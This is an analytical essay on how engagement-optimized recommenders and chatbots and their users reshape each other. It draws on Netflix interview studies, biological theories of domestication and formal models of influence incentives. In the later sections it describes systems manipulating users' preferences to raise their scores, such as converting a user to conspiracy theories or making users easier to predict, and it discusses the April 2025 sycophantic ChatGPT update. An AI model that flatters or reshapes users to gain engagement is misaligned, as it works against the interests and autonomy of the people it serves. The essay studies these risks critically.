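# Mutual domestication: how engagement-optimized AI systems and their users shape each other

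## What mutual domestication means

Mutual domestication is the process in which users fit a system into their lives while the system shapes users to fit its requirements. In practice, a company adjusts its product according to how much people use it, and the people using it adjust as well. Media researchers introduced the term in a study of Netflix, but it can also describe social media feeds, chatbots and AI companions (chat programs that play the part of a friend or partner).

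Lara, a 26-year-old Netflix subscriber in Costa Rica, got angry when her sister watched soap operas on her profile and the suggestions changed to match. She found the new suggestions embarrassing and told her sister to get her own account and "stop polluting my profile". *The Mutual Domestication of Users and Algorithmic Recommendations on Netflix* (Siles, Espinoza-Rojas and colleagues, 2019) reports similar accounts from other subscribers. Some opened extra profiles, and others borrowed another person's account to watch things they were unsure about, so that their own suggestions wouldn't change. Lara sees this as routine upkeep of a profile that is hers and that she wants to work.

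Keeping profiles separate also gives Netflix cleaner data, because each film Lara plays on an unshared profile is evidence about her alone. *Deep learning for recommender systems*, by the Netflix engineers Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, explains that because Netflix relies on monthly subscriptions, it can measure the value of its recommendations by how many more members stay. So while Lara gets fewer soap operas, Netflix can better estimate what keeps her subscribed. She also now does some work that helps the system, by keeping each profile to one person and considering what her viewing will record about her.

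### How households tame a machine

The older half of the idea, that people domesticate technology, comes from Roger Silverstone, a British media scholar. Haddon (2007), in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*, traces it to a 1992 essay by Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley, who borrowed the metaphor from the taming of wild animals. A television or home computer is foreign to a household at first, and its members have to make it their own.

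Silverstone and his collaborators divided domestication into four processes. Appropriation is how a technology enters the home, including who wants it, who objects and who pays. Objectification is finding a place for it, such as the corner of the living room that the chairs then face. Incorporation is fitting it into the daily routine. In conversion, people express something about themselves to those outside the home by talking about the technology or showing it off. The first project followed 20 nuclear families, and later ones studied teleworkers, single parents and people nearing or entering retirement. The researchers paid close attention to household rules and quarrels over them.

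Silverstone meant domestication partly as an answer to technological determinism, the view that machines determine how people live, and in his account the household does most of the taming. But designers also play a part. In *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies*, Silverstone and Haddon (1996) argued that designers anticipate the home and that households finish the design. The Burndept radio receiver of 1924 had exposed wires and valves. Later manufacturers hid these parts in a wooden cabinet that matched the furniture, a step Silverstone and Haddon call pre-domestication. Designers also have to imagine a user and then attract one, and they often get this wrong. Philips launched its CD-i multimedia player for people bent on self-improvement, but had to rethink after the launch because it attracted different buyers who wanted different software. Silverstone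 and Haddon looked at four early purchases, and two of the machines were abandoned or given away within six months.

This two-way influence is older than recommendation algorithms. Siles (2024), in *Domesticación mutua*, points out that Silverstone took it for granted that television also consumed its audience. Makers can now respond faster and to each user individually. A wooden radio cabinet did not change after it was sold, and Philips learned about its customers slowly, through retailers, magazine editors and market research. Netflix, by contrast, logs what each member plays and rearranges that member's home page.

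### Five dynamics on Netflix

Siles and colleagues interviewed 25 heavy Netflix users in Costa Rica between January 2017 and February 2018. Each person opened their Netflix account on a computer, with the screen projected for the researchers, and described what was there and how they usually chose what to watch. The researchers then compared the interviews with Netflix's public statements about its methods. They concluded that people work recommendations into their daily lives while Netflix tries to turn its users into "ideal consumers", and they grouped their findings into five dynamics that reinforce one another.

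Lara's quarrel with her sister is an example of personalization, in which users build an individual relationship with the platform. They choose a language and an avatar, guard their profiles, and take the label "because you watched" as an explanation of how the platform works. Netflix selects the rows, titles and even the artwork that each member sees.

Integration means weighing recommendations against everything else that guides a person's choices. Catalina, who runs an audiovisual production company, said she seldom watched something because Netflix had suggested it and far more often followed recommendations from people. Sofía, a university professor, sometimes watched romantic films she thought were awful so she could use them as examples when teaching gender studies. Netflix also draws on outside opinion and has said that it feeds box-office results and critics' reviews into its models.

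The rituals were mostly ordinary. Jimena, a freelance consultant, put on a show for company while she ate lunch or ironed, even one she had seen "a thousand times". On Saturdays, Monica chose a film with her mother and sister, going through the genre menus one by one until they found something all three liked. Netflix tracks the device, the hour and the day of the week, and can use them to fit its suggestions to the occasion.

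Users resisted more by complaining than by refusing to use Netflix. Fernando, an LGBTI rights activist, knew that Netflix had an LGBTI category and could not understand why it never appeared among his suggestions. Others resented paying the US price for a smaller catalogue, and a few disguised their location to reach the American one, which Netflix forbade and sometimes blocked. Nobody in the sample had cancelled for any reason except lack of money.

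In conversion, users talk about what they watch with other people. Adriana, who works in public relations, traded viewing tips in a WhatsApp group of about ten people spread across Latin America and Spain. María watched one series mainly to have something to talk about with friends she loved. Netflix built features for seeing what friends were watching, including a link to Facebook in 2013, but few people adopted them. Users kept recommending Netflix shows to each other on other companies' apps.

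These interviews are good evidence of what people do and how they understand it, but weak evidence of cause and effect. Siles and colleagues looked for people who called themselves heavy users, recruiting 20 through a call on social media and the rest through those 20. Most were well educated, and many of the early volunteers worked in communications. Without light or former users for comparison, we can't tell whether the recommendations made these people heavy viewers or whether heavy viewers just have more to say about recommendations. The finding that almost nobody quits is also weak, because most people who had quit wouldn't answer a call for heavy users. Each person was interviewed only once, for 53 minutes on average, so the study couldn't observe tastes as they changed.

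Memory is also unreliable evidence of how much recommendations shape viewing. Catalina thought Netflix's suggestions accounted for a tiny share of her viewing, while the company estimated that 75% of its members' viewing came from some sort of recommendation. Both could be right. A friend who suggested a show to Catalina may have first found it through an algorithm, and neither she nor her interviewer could know. More fundamentally, Siles and colleagues concede that they cannot easily tell how much of their interviewees' sense of control Netflix had designed.

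### The feedback loop

Computer scientists describe the same exchange in terms of data. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) starts with the recommender, a program that suggests items or content to fit a person's tastes or requests. The paper includes shopping sites, navigation apps and chatbots in this category, as well as video services. A recommender learns from user feedback. Some feedback is explicit, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating, but much of it is implicit, such as plays, clicks and other traces that people leave without meaning to rate anything. Training adjusts the program until its suggestions score better on some measure computed from this feedback, and retraining repeats the process on newer data.

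The feedback loop is the cycle in which users' choices train a system whose outputs then shape their next choices. Steck and colleagues describe how it distorts Netflix's data. Members are more likely to play what the home page displays prominently, so the viewing records used to train the next model partly reflect what was displayed earlier. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a starker case, from a simulation by Ensign and others, in which users' tastes play no part. A program sends police to the districts with the most predicted crime, the officers find crime where they are, and their reports go back into the program. It keeps sending them to the same districts, and the simulated map of crime drifts away from the historical one.

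Pedreschi and colleagues call the long-run result coevolution, a term that should apply only when each party adapts to changes in the other. If Netflix retrains its model on Lara's viewing but she keeps choosing as before, only the model has adapted. To show that both are adapting, a researcher would need to know what the platform showed people in each round of the feedback loop, how they reacted, and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. Pedreschi and colleagues found that existing studies typically include data on users' choices and little else, partly because the platforms own the data.

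Simulations fill some of the gap, and they suggest that the loop can have effects no single user would notice. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) modelled shoppers and music listeners whose recommender retrains periodically on their behaviour. As more of them followed its suggestions, each person's consumption could become more varied, while demand across the whole population often concentrated on items that were already popular. The size of these effects depended on the type of recommender and the market, and the results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how people respond.

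### Three places where adaptation happens

In mutual domestication, adaptation occurs in the person, in the model and among versions of the product. The summary "the system adapts to the user and the user to the system" doesn't distinguish between these.

People adapt by learning. Lara worked out a rule from the "because you watched" label and began to act on it. Jimena paired a show with lunch. In the strict sense, a habit is behaviour that is triggered by a cue and persists after its outcome has lost value. Jimena's viewing may or may not qualify, because she still seemed to get the company she wanted from it.

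A model adapts when engineers retrain it, and how it changes depends heavily on the score they use. Engagement optimization means training, tuning or selecting a product by how much people use it, return to it or approve of it. Most recommenders aim for an immediate response, such as a click on the item being shown. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This method can also account for a whole sequence of actions, so that a suggestion today gets credit for making later suggestions work better.

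*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a system of this long-sighted kind that Spotify uses to recommend podcasts. The researchers noticed that the shows a listener is most likely to try are often not the ones that listener will stick with. So they built "stickiness models", which estimate how attached a listener will become to a show over the long term, and used them to choose what to recommend. In one test, listening time attributable to recommendations rose by 81% over 60 days for the affected users. Maystre and colleagues say openly that they aim to foster listening habits, but by this they mean regular return to a show, and people may keep returning for 60 days because they have found podcasts they like.

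Companies also choose among versions of a product through A/B tests. They give one version to a random group of users and another to a second group, compare the results, and keep the version that does better. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that Netflix improved its algorithms partly through A/B tests of whether members stayed and how much they watched over the medium term. The article appeared a little over a year before the interviews in Costa Rica began. The people interviewed were using versions that had been kept after such tests, and they probably did not know that the tests took place.

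This last kind of adaptation can keep people using a product without anybody intending it. Suppose one of two candidate versions leaves users a little more reliant on it. They come back more often, so the company keeps that version. Nobody needs to know about the reliance, because a count of returning users is the same whether people come back for something useful or because the product has changed them.

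Something close to this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, with an update to the model behind ChatGPT. The Decoder, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that a candidate version labelled "HH" did best in A/B tests because users returned to it more often, and that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company released the update because users who tried it responded well, even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's written rules for the model already discouraged flattery, so the tests had favoured behaviour it says it did not want. The episode doesn't show that any user's tastes or habits changed.

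It is still unclear when a product reshapes its users so that they keep using it, rather than just learning what they like, and how anyone could tell which party is steering the other. Steering here means causing the other party's long-run behaviour or preferences to move towards one's own target. Lara would say that she steers her Netflix profile, while an engineer watching the retention figures might claim to steer Lara. The usual way to settle such a dispute is to compare people who use the system with similar people who don't. But *Social Physics* (2026), a survey of how physicists study society, points out that recommenders and generative assistants now intervene on such a scale that often no untreated group remains.

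## What biology says about domestication, and how far it applies

Silverstone and his collaborators took their metaphor from the taming of wild animals, but biologists distinguish taming from domestication. A tame animal has learned to tolerate people during its own lifetime, and its young must learn this again. Domestication changes a population genetically over many generations, so that its young differ from their wild relatives at birth. By this standard, Lara and the other Netflix subscribers are at most tame, because they learned what they know about recommendations and their children won't inherit it.

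Biology can still help answer two questions the Netflix interviews couldn't settle: how two parties reshape each other when neither plans to, and how to tell a relationship that benefits both from one in which one party lives off the other.

### Three routes to a domestic animal

Melinda Zeder, an American archaeologist, defines domestication as a relationship between people and another organism that lasts for generations and benefits both. In it, people take over the organism's care and control to get a predictable supply of something they want. Evolutionary biologists measure benefit only by surviving offspring, so sheep benefit even though people eat them, because farmers keep far more sheep alive than would survive in the wild. Many biologists also use "domestication" for relationships that don't involve people, since leafcutter ants tend the fungus they feed on.

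Zeder describes three pathways to domestication in mammals. On the commensal pathway, animals such as the ancestors of dogs and cats came to people for food and adapted to living near them. On the prey pathway, hunters began to manage the animals they hunted, including sheep, goats and cattle. On the directed pathway, people set out to capture and tame a species for a particular job, as they did with horses. The directed pathway came late. Horses became domestic about 5,500 years ago, compared with at least 15,000 years ago for dogs.

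The pathways differ in how much intent they require. According to *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism*, the prey and directed pathways need deliberate behaviour that biologists have observed only in humans. The commensal pathway doesn't, so a fish could domesticate an invertebrate. Even hunters who managed a herd were probably trying to maintain their supply of meat rather than create a new kind of animal. Larson (2014) uses Zeder's pathways to model how animals became domestic without deliberate selection by people.

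The archaeologist David Rindos had made the general case for unplanned domestication in the 1980s. He argued that crops came about as people and plants gradually adapted to each other, and wrote that one might equally well say "the plants chose humans to protect and disseminate them". Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, trace the idea back to Darwin, who described how people change a breed just by keeping the animals they value most and killing the rest. Most archaeologists in Rindos's day thought farming was a deliberate invention, and they reacted to his argument with hostility. Opinion has since moved towards his view. Zeder (2011), in *The Origins of Agriculture in the Near East*, described a picture of early farming "dramatically different" from the older one. Many scholars still think, though, that people bred some species on purpose.

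People can select for traits they don't want, as farmers do with weeds. They pull up the weeds they recognise, so the plants that look most like the crop survive and set seed. Over many seasons, the weed comes to resemble the crop. Some of these weeds eventually became crops themselves, probably including rye and oats.

A company choosing among versions of a product can make the farmer's mistake. OpenAI's written rules discouraged flattery, yet its tests in April 2025 favoured a version that flattered people. If a company then removes only the flattery its testers recognise, the flattery they miss will remain.

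### Did wheat domesticate humans?

Michael Pollan, Yuval Noah Harari and James Scott helped popularize Rindos's question of who domesticated whom. The best-known answer is that wheat domesticated us, because people cleared land for a wild grass, watered it, guarded it and carried its seed around the world.

The genetic change in wheat is easy to see in the rachis, the stalk that holds the grains together in the ear. In wild wheat the rachis is mostly brittle and breaks when the grain ripens, scattering the seeds, but in domesticated wheat it is tough and holds the grain until someone threshes it. Harvesting probably caused much of this change, and nobody had to know anything about the rachis for that to happen. People who cut ripe ears and carried them home lost the loose grain and kept the grain that held on. When they sowed part of that harvest, the next field had a slightly larger share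 of plants with a tough rachis.

Spengler and colleagues add that wild populations already contained both forms, and that domestication changed the proportions. To identify domesticated wheat, an archaeologist therefore needs to find a high share of tough rachises across a whole field or store of seed, rather than just one.

There is much less evidence of change in humans. Some farming populations, though not all, make more amylase, an enzyme in saliva that breaks down starch. Spengler and colleagues call this arguably one of the only clear cases left, because researchers have challenged or disproved the main textbook examples of human genes changing along with farming.

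People changed a great deal in other ways. They settled near their fields, stored grain and arranged the year around sowing and harvest. But they passed these practices on by teaching, so a farmer's baby raised among hunters would have grown up to hunt.

The saying that wheat domesticated people is wrong by Zeder's definition, because wheat doesn't manage anybody and almost all the genetic change was in the wheat. But it is right that both changed. Wheat changed through selection, while people changed through learning, and what they learned helped wheat spread. That makes wheat a closer comparison for a recommendation feed than a dog or a sheep, since a feed also changes through selection while its users learn.

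### How a partnership turns into exploitation

Biologists classify close relationships between species by what each party gains or loses on balance. In mutualism, both gain. Gut bacteria, for example, get food, and their host gets better digestion and immunity. In commensalism, one gains and the other is largely unaffected, as when a wolf eats scraps people have thrown away. In parasitism, one gains at the other's expense, as head lice do.

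It is difficult to judge whether a phone benefits its user on balance. It may help someone manage their diabetes and also keep them awake until two in the morning. Whether that person gains overall depends on the size of each effect and on what they would have done without the phone. The answer can differ between two people with the same phone, or between two apps on it.

A relationship can also move from one category to another, because natural selection favours whatever leaves a partner with more offspring, whether or not the other partner suffers. On the Great Barrier Reef, bluestreak cleaner wrasse set up cleaning stations where they eat dead skin, loose scales and parasites off larger fish, called clients. Both benefit, but sometimes a wrasse cheats and nips the client. Clients may respond by chasing the cleaner or staying away in future, which biologists call policing.

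A simplified sum shows why policing works. Say a nip earns the cleaner extra food worth *g*. The client notices and responds with probability *p*, and that response costs the cleaner future meals worth *L*. On average, nipping pays when

*g* > *p* × *L*

Cleaners don't have to work this out, because those that nip when the gain outweighs the expected loss will eat better. Cheating can become worthwhile even if the cleaner gains no more from each nip than before. Clients may get worse at noticing, which lowers *p*, or they may have nowhere else to go and come back anyway, which lowers *L*.

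*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance" as a model for how people and AI might live together. The wrasse are a reason to take the governance condition seriously, because they show that a history of mutual benefit won't stop a partner from cheating once it can gain by doing so.

### Are smartphones parasites or parts of our minds?

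Rachael Brown, a philosopher of science at the Australian National University, and Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, applied this framework to phones in a 2025 paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. They also set out the argument for general readers in an article that ScienceAlert republished.

Some philosophers think the tools we think with can be parts of our minds. If someone relies on a notebook to remember things, the notebook does a job that memory does for other people, so it arguably counts as part of that person's mind. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023) considers whether the same is true of phones and laptops, and notes that the answer could affect how we design these devices and how the law protects them.

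Brown and Brooks object that a notebook, unlike a phone, has no one's goals built into it. In a passage that Downes (2025) quotes, they write that a phone's activity partly reflects "the goals and desires of the companies that produced it" and of the companies behind its apps. They accept that phones began as mutualists, useful for finding the way, looking things up and keeping in touch. Then some of the most popular apps came to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users. Meanwhile, users lost sleep, saw their offline relationships weaken and developed mood disorders. This fits the biological definition of parasitism, in which one party benefits and the other is harmed.

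Brown and Brooks's account of policing fits the wrasse calculation well. Phone users are bad at detecting exploitation because companies don't advertise the features they design to keep people picking up the phone. Users are also badly placed to respond, because someone who needs the phone for banking or government services can't stay away from it as a fish can stay away from a cleaner. Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice won't reliably fix the relationship, and favour collective measures such as legal limits on addictive features.

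The claim that phones harm their users overall needs the most support. A head louse does nothing useful for its host, but phones do a great deal for people, so a list of harms doesn't establish that the harms outweigh the benefits. It also matters whether phones caused the harms, since people who sleep badly may reach for their phones more. In ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), Brown limits the comparison with parasites to "at least some of the time". Talking to ANU Reporter, she stressed how phones have helped people with disabilities and diabetes, and said it was hard to know whether AI tools make us dumber or free our minds for other tasks. The comparison is therefore defensible only for particular apps, users and times.

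Downes reads the paper as offering a third option between phones as parts of the mind and phones as parasites, in which they are "symbiotic partners" that can do good as well as harm. That seems a fair reading, but it settles little, because symbiosis includes parasitism. It still matters whether phones do their users more good than harm.

The two original options are also compatible. If a phone really is part of its owner's mind because it does much of their remembering and navigating, a company that can change the phone's behaviour has a more direct way to influence that person than it would have through an ordinary tool. The extended-mind view would therefore make Brown and Brooks's worry more serious.

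### Could AI change human genes?

Brooks (2024), in *Smaller brains?*, also asks whether AI could affect human evolution in the literal sense, and starts with the example of wolves. When wolves began to hang around people some 30,000 years ago, people chased off or killed the more reactive ones. The calmer wolves left more young, so domestication did not require anyone to intend it. Similarly, if AI affects which people have children, and the people affected differ genetically, it will change the frequency of some genes.

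Brooks gives several ways this might happen. Computers already store some of what we would otherwise remember, so a large brain may become less of an advantage, and smaller heads make birth safer for mother and child. If social media deprives people of the sleep and company they need, those who can ignore posts designed to enrage them may have more descendants. Chatbots that act as friends or lovers could affect who finds a partner, and Brooks thinks they probably already do. In his journal article, as summarised in Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways*, he also predicts selection on attention spans, personality types and susceptibility to mood disorders.

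Brooks calls this speculation and says evolution is hard to predict even for organisms in controlled conditions. He expects the genetic effects to be small compared with AI's immediate effects on people's lives and culture. The Max Planck Society's *Symbiosis between humans and artificial intelligence?*, which presents the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey's ideas, makes a bolder forecast of far-reaching effects on human evolution.

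The prediction about brain size also rests on disputed history. Brooks writes that human brains have shrunk over recent millennia because people could share knowledge and write it down. Jeremy DeSilva and other researchers had argued in 2021 that brains shrank about 3,000 years ago, for similar reasons. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction...*, reexamined the data and rejected that conclusion. According to *No, the human brain did not shrink 3,000 years ago* (2022), more than half of the 987 skulls came from the last 100 years of a 9.8-million-year span, which leaves few for dating a change. DeSilva (2023) replied that the idea of a recent reduction is old and less controversial than the critics suggested, and quoted an anthropologist who in 1934 saw signs of it in European skulls.

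DeSilva may well be right that brains got smaller, but that wouldn't show that shared knowledge was the cause, and Brooks's forecast depends on both. In any case, recommendation feeds have existed for roughly one human generation and capable chatbots for only a few years, so whatever these products have done to people so far, they have not changed the gene pool to any extent worth measuring.

### Who predicts whom

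Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, proposes that the kind of relationship two parties have, and how stable it is, depends on how well each can predict the other. Humans have usually had the advantage, as a shepherd can predict the sheep better than they can predict the shepherd. Loewith suggests that AI may be the first thing we have lived with that can predict us, including our thoughts and plans, better than we can predict it. The paper grades prediction from simple rules up to a speculative "mindreading", and uses these grades to map past, present and possible future relationships.

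This hypothesis is hard to test because the two sides predict different things. Netflix predicts which title Lara will play next, while Lara predicts, fairly accurately, which suggestions will appear if her sister watches a soap opera. To compare them fairly, someone would have to decide which predictions count and how to score them.

Prediction also differs from control. A weather forecaster can predict rain without causing it. To steer someone, a system needs to predict how they will respond to each action it could take, then choose among those actions by their results. A company can even steer people without understanding any individual, by keeping whichever version does best in A/B tests.

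Still, Loewith's idea helps explain why policing might fail. A client fish has to know what honest cleaning feels like before it can notice a nip. Likewise, a user who can't anticipate how a feed would behave if it served only their interests is unlikely to notice when it doesn't.

### Testing the analogy

Wheat is the best biological match so far, so it makes sense to see where the match breaks down.

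| | Wheat | An engagement-optimized product | Its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets passed on | Genes, in the seed | Code and learned settings, copied into the next version | Habits and know-how, through memory, teaching and imitation |
| What varies | Plants in a field | Candidate versions, many of them designed | People, and the same person over time |
| What decides which variants last | Which grain people gather and sow | Test scores and managers' judgement | What each person finds rewarding or useful |
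| Time needed for change | Many plant generations | Days to months | Minutes to years |
| Who benefits | The plant's descendants, and farmers | Mainly the company | Some users more than others, and some not at all |

Inheritance is the biggest difference. Tough-stalked wheat passes that trait to its offspring, but a user's habits end with the user unless other people pick them up. The habits can also fade, or the user can decide to break them. Spengler and colleagues would not call any of this domestication, because they reserve the word for change that passes to the next generation and use terms such as conditioning and training for what an individual learns. Pedreschi and colleagues can describe humans and AI as "coevolving" only because their use of the term does not require genes.

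An engagement-optimized AI system is a better candidate for domestication than its users are. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) defines domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an environment that people have made, and calls a population domestic if it can't sustain itself anywhere else. Software isn't alive, so it doesn't strictly qualify. But its versions vary, people copy and select among them, and none would run for long without someone paying for the servers. Human populations sustained themselves without recommendation feeds until recently.

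Selection can also change a group of users without changing any individual in it. When people drove off reactive wolves, the wolves that remained around the camp were calmer on average, even though no wolf had yet changed its behaviour. Similarly, a feed that annoys some of its users will lose them, and those who remain will look, on average, more content and more compliant than the original group. A comparison of this year's users with last year's could therefore mistake departures for a change in people's tastes. To distinguish the two, researchers need to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

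A phone does not benefit from its owner's attention as a louse benefits from feeding on its host. The phone's maker, the app companies and their advertisers collect the money, so if there is a parasite here, it is a company acting through the product. A model also gains nothing, in the biological sense, when engineers keep it for another round of training. A company's interests can also diverge from its product's scores. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering update although the update had tested well.

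"Benefit" also means something different for users than it does in biology. Biologists can say that domestication benefited sheep because there are so many of them. Whether a chatbot benefits its users depends on how their lives go, by standards they could accept, and neither the number of children they have nor the hours they spend using it measures that.

Anyone who borrows from biology should therefore avoid suggesting that users are changing permanently, or that they are becoming a docile breed unable to live without their keepers. They should also be wary of treating "domestication" as a verdict, because the word alone doesn't show whether users are better or worse off. Zeder's definition implies that both sides gain, while the definition that Spengler and colleagues propose is so broad that, as *Unravelling domestication* observes, it includes rats and body lice.

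The claims about selection apply much better outside biology, because they don't depend on genes. Repeated selection can produce a trait that no one wanted, as weeding did. A useful partner can become harmful if it benefits from cheating, which is more likely when the other side can't detect the cheating or can't leave. These claims hold for any process that copies some variants more than others, including a company's product tests.

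### Three criteria that don't need genes

Three criteria from biology can apply to mutual domestication in the media researchers' sense. One is reciprocal change, which coevolution also requires. The product and its users must each adapt to the other in lasting ways.

The system must also benefit from the change in the user, and many changes don't meet this condition. Someone who learns Spanish from an app and cancels the subscription as a result has changed a great deal, but the company has lost a customer. The condition is met when a user can no longer fall asleep without an app's bedtime stories, because this dependence raises the number of returning users.

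The remaining criterion is how much better or worse off the user is overall than they would otherwise have been. The company's count of returning users can't measure this.

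## Why an optimizer can gain by changing its users

A company gains when a user can no longer fall asleep without its bedtime stories, even if nobody at the company planned it. Whether training pushes a product to cause such changes depends on what engineers score and when. A training objective has an influence incentive if changing the user raises the system's score.

A system has an incentive to change its users' preferences only if what it shows them can change those preferences, its score comes from users after their preferences have changed, and its training credits earlier actions with later scores. Training can do this by adding up rewards over many steps, a span called the horizon, or someone can compare finished systems and keep those with the best results.

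People's preferences do seem to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people often do something first and come to like it afterwards, so a feed that changes what people watch may also change what they enjoy. They rely on earlier psychology rather than a new experiment, but their argument weakens the common defence that behavioural design only influences what people do, not what they want.

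Engagement scores also reflect people's current preferences. If a feed increased Lara's interest in crime dramas last month, her plays this month still count in full. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still do well on such measures, as long as the person stayed engaged.

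To benefit the optimizer, the change must also increase engagement. It might do so because more content is available for some tastes than for others, or because people with one strong preference engage more than people with several mild ones.

### The conspiracy example

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how these conditions combine. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function stays fixed, which suits chess because winning always has the same value.

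People change their minds, so Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, consists of:

- *S*, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, where a cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- *A*, the actions open to the system
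- *T*, a rule giving the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action
- *R*, a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

The system can therefore change the person, and the person can then score the same action differently. The model leaves open which version of the person should do the scoring. A recommender trained on clicks settles this by default, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. If its horizon is *H* steps, its training maximizes

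Σ *R*(θₜ, *sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ*₊₁), summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1

where θₜ, *sₜ* and *aₜ* are the cognitive state, the world state and the action at step *t*. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In that natural state, Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores another theory at +100 and being left alone at −100. The system's total depends on how many steps it counts:

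| Horizon | Conspiracy theories at every step | Nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 4 steps | 200 | 40 |

Over *H* steps, influencing Bob scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1) and leaving him alone scores 10*H*. Influence therefore scores higher whenever *H* is greater than two, and no mixture of the two actions does better. This is because the total includes Bob's original objection only once but his new enthusiasm at every later step.

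The exact numbers matter less than they seem to. Say the first act of influence costs *c*, each later one earns *b*, and leaving the person alone earns *n* per step. Influence then pays when

(*b* − *n*) × *H* > *b* + *c*

If *b* is larger than *n*, the system gains from influencing the person over a long enough horizon, however much the person objected at first. If *b* is no larger than *n*, it never gains. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return from the second. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best the system could get without the change, a long enough horizon creates an influence incentive.

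If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could give it a score far below −100, low enough to outweigh everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues argue that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and each would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's. In practice, a recommender rarely lets Bob express dread at all. It counts clicks, and a skipped video may look much the same whether he was bored or horrified.

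An influence incentive doesn't by itself show that the influence is bad. An appendix to the paper gives the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after exercising she is glad it did. Many people who would object to converting Bob would accept nudging Diana, even though the mathematics is identical in both cases. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose scores should count and find problems with all of them.

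### Scoring by the original preferences

One apparent remedy is to score everything by the preferences a person had at the start. Engineers do something like this when they model what a person wants and then train a system against that fixed model. If Bob starts in his natural state, the remedy works and the system doesn't change his preferences.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers build the model, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he later returns to his natural state by chance and no longer wants them, the system does best by converting him again, because his new wishes don't affect the score. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the model from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will probably ask to stay one.

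They describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot. Charlie endorses some unhealthy thought patterns when he starts using it, and the engineers train it on his preferences at that time. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them on his own.

Scoring a system by its users' initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system scored by that ambition does best by encouraging him to become one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and would score his situation at −10 per step, but it still counts as a success under his initial preferences. This objective doesn't reward making Derek easier to please, but the system still changes his preferences because living as a poet changes them.

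### Shortening the horizon

With a horizon of one or two steps, a system gains nothing by converting Bob. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes many steps, since training can't discover a plan longer than the period it covers. But companies have ordinary commercial reasons to prefer long horizons, as Spotify did when it chose podcasts that listeners would stick with.

A short horizon can also cause harm. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust later recommendations less. A system trained only on the next click will favour clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will account for the later clicks that clickbait loses. Carroll and colleagues report that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, and that the approach worked against clickbait.

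They count clickbait as an influence incentive because their definition is broad. It covers any objective whose best policies all change how the user's preferences develop, compared with the system doing nothing, even if the change is a by-product. Clickbait doesn't qualify in a narrower sense, because the user's disillusionment lowers the later score.

Influencing a user sometimes scores better than leaving them alone only at intermediate planning horizons. In one constructed example, leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the points per step eventually falling below zero. Influence has the lower total at horizons of up to 5 steps, the higher total from 6 to 15, and the lower total again from 16 onwards, so an engineer who checked only 5 and 16 steps would miss the problem.

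Real products can influence users in many ways at once, and each may benefit the optimizer over a different range of time horizons. Carroll and colleagues imagine engineers lengthening a recommender's time horizon to get rid of clickbait, which gives it enough time to learn how to encourage addictive use. Changing the horizon may be worthwhile to prevent a particular harm, but it can't, in general, remove incentives to influence users.

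### When somebody selects among short-sighted learners

A short horizon is even less reliable when engineers train several systems and keep the most successful. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict. The researchers use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm itself causes. Here, the data could change because individual users develop different interests or because users who are hard to predict leave.

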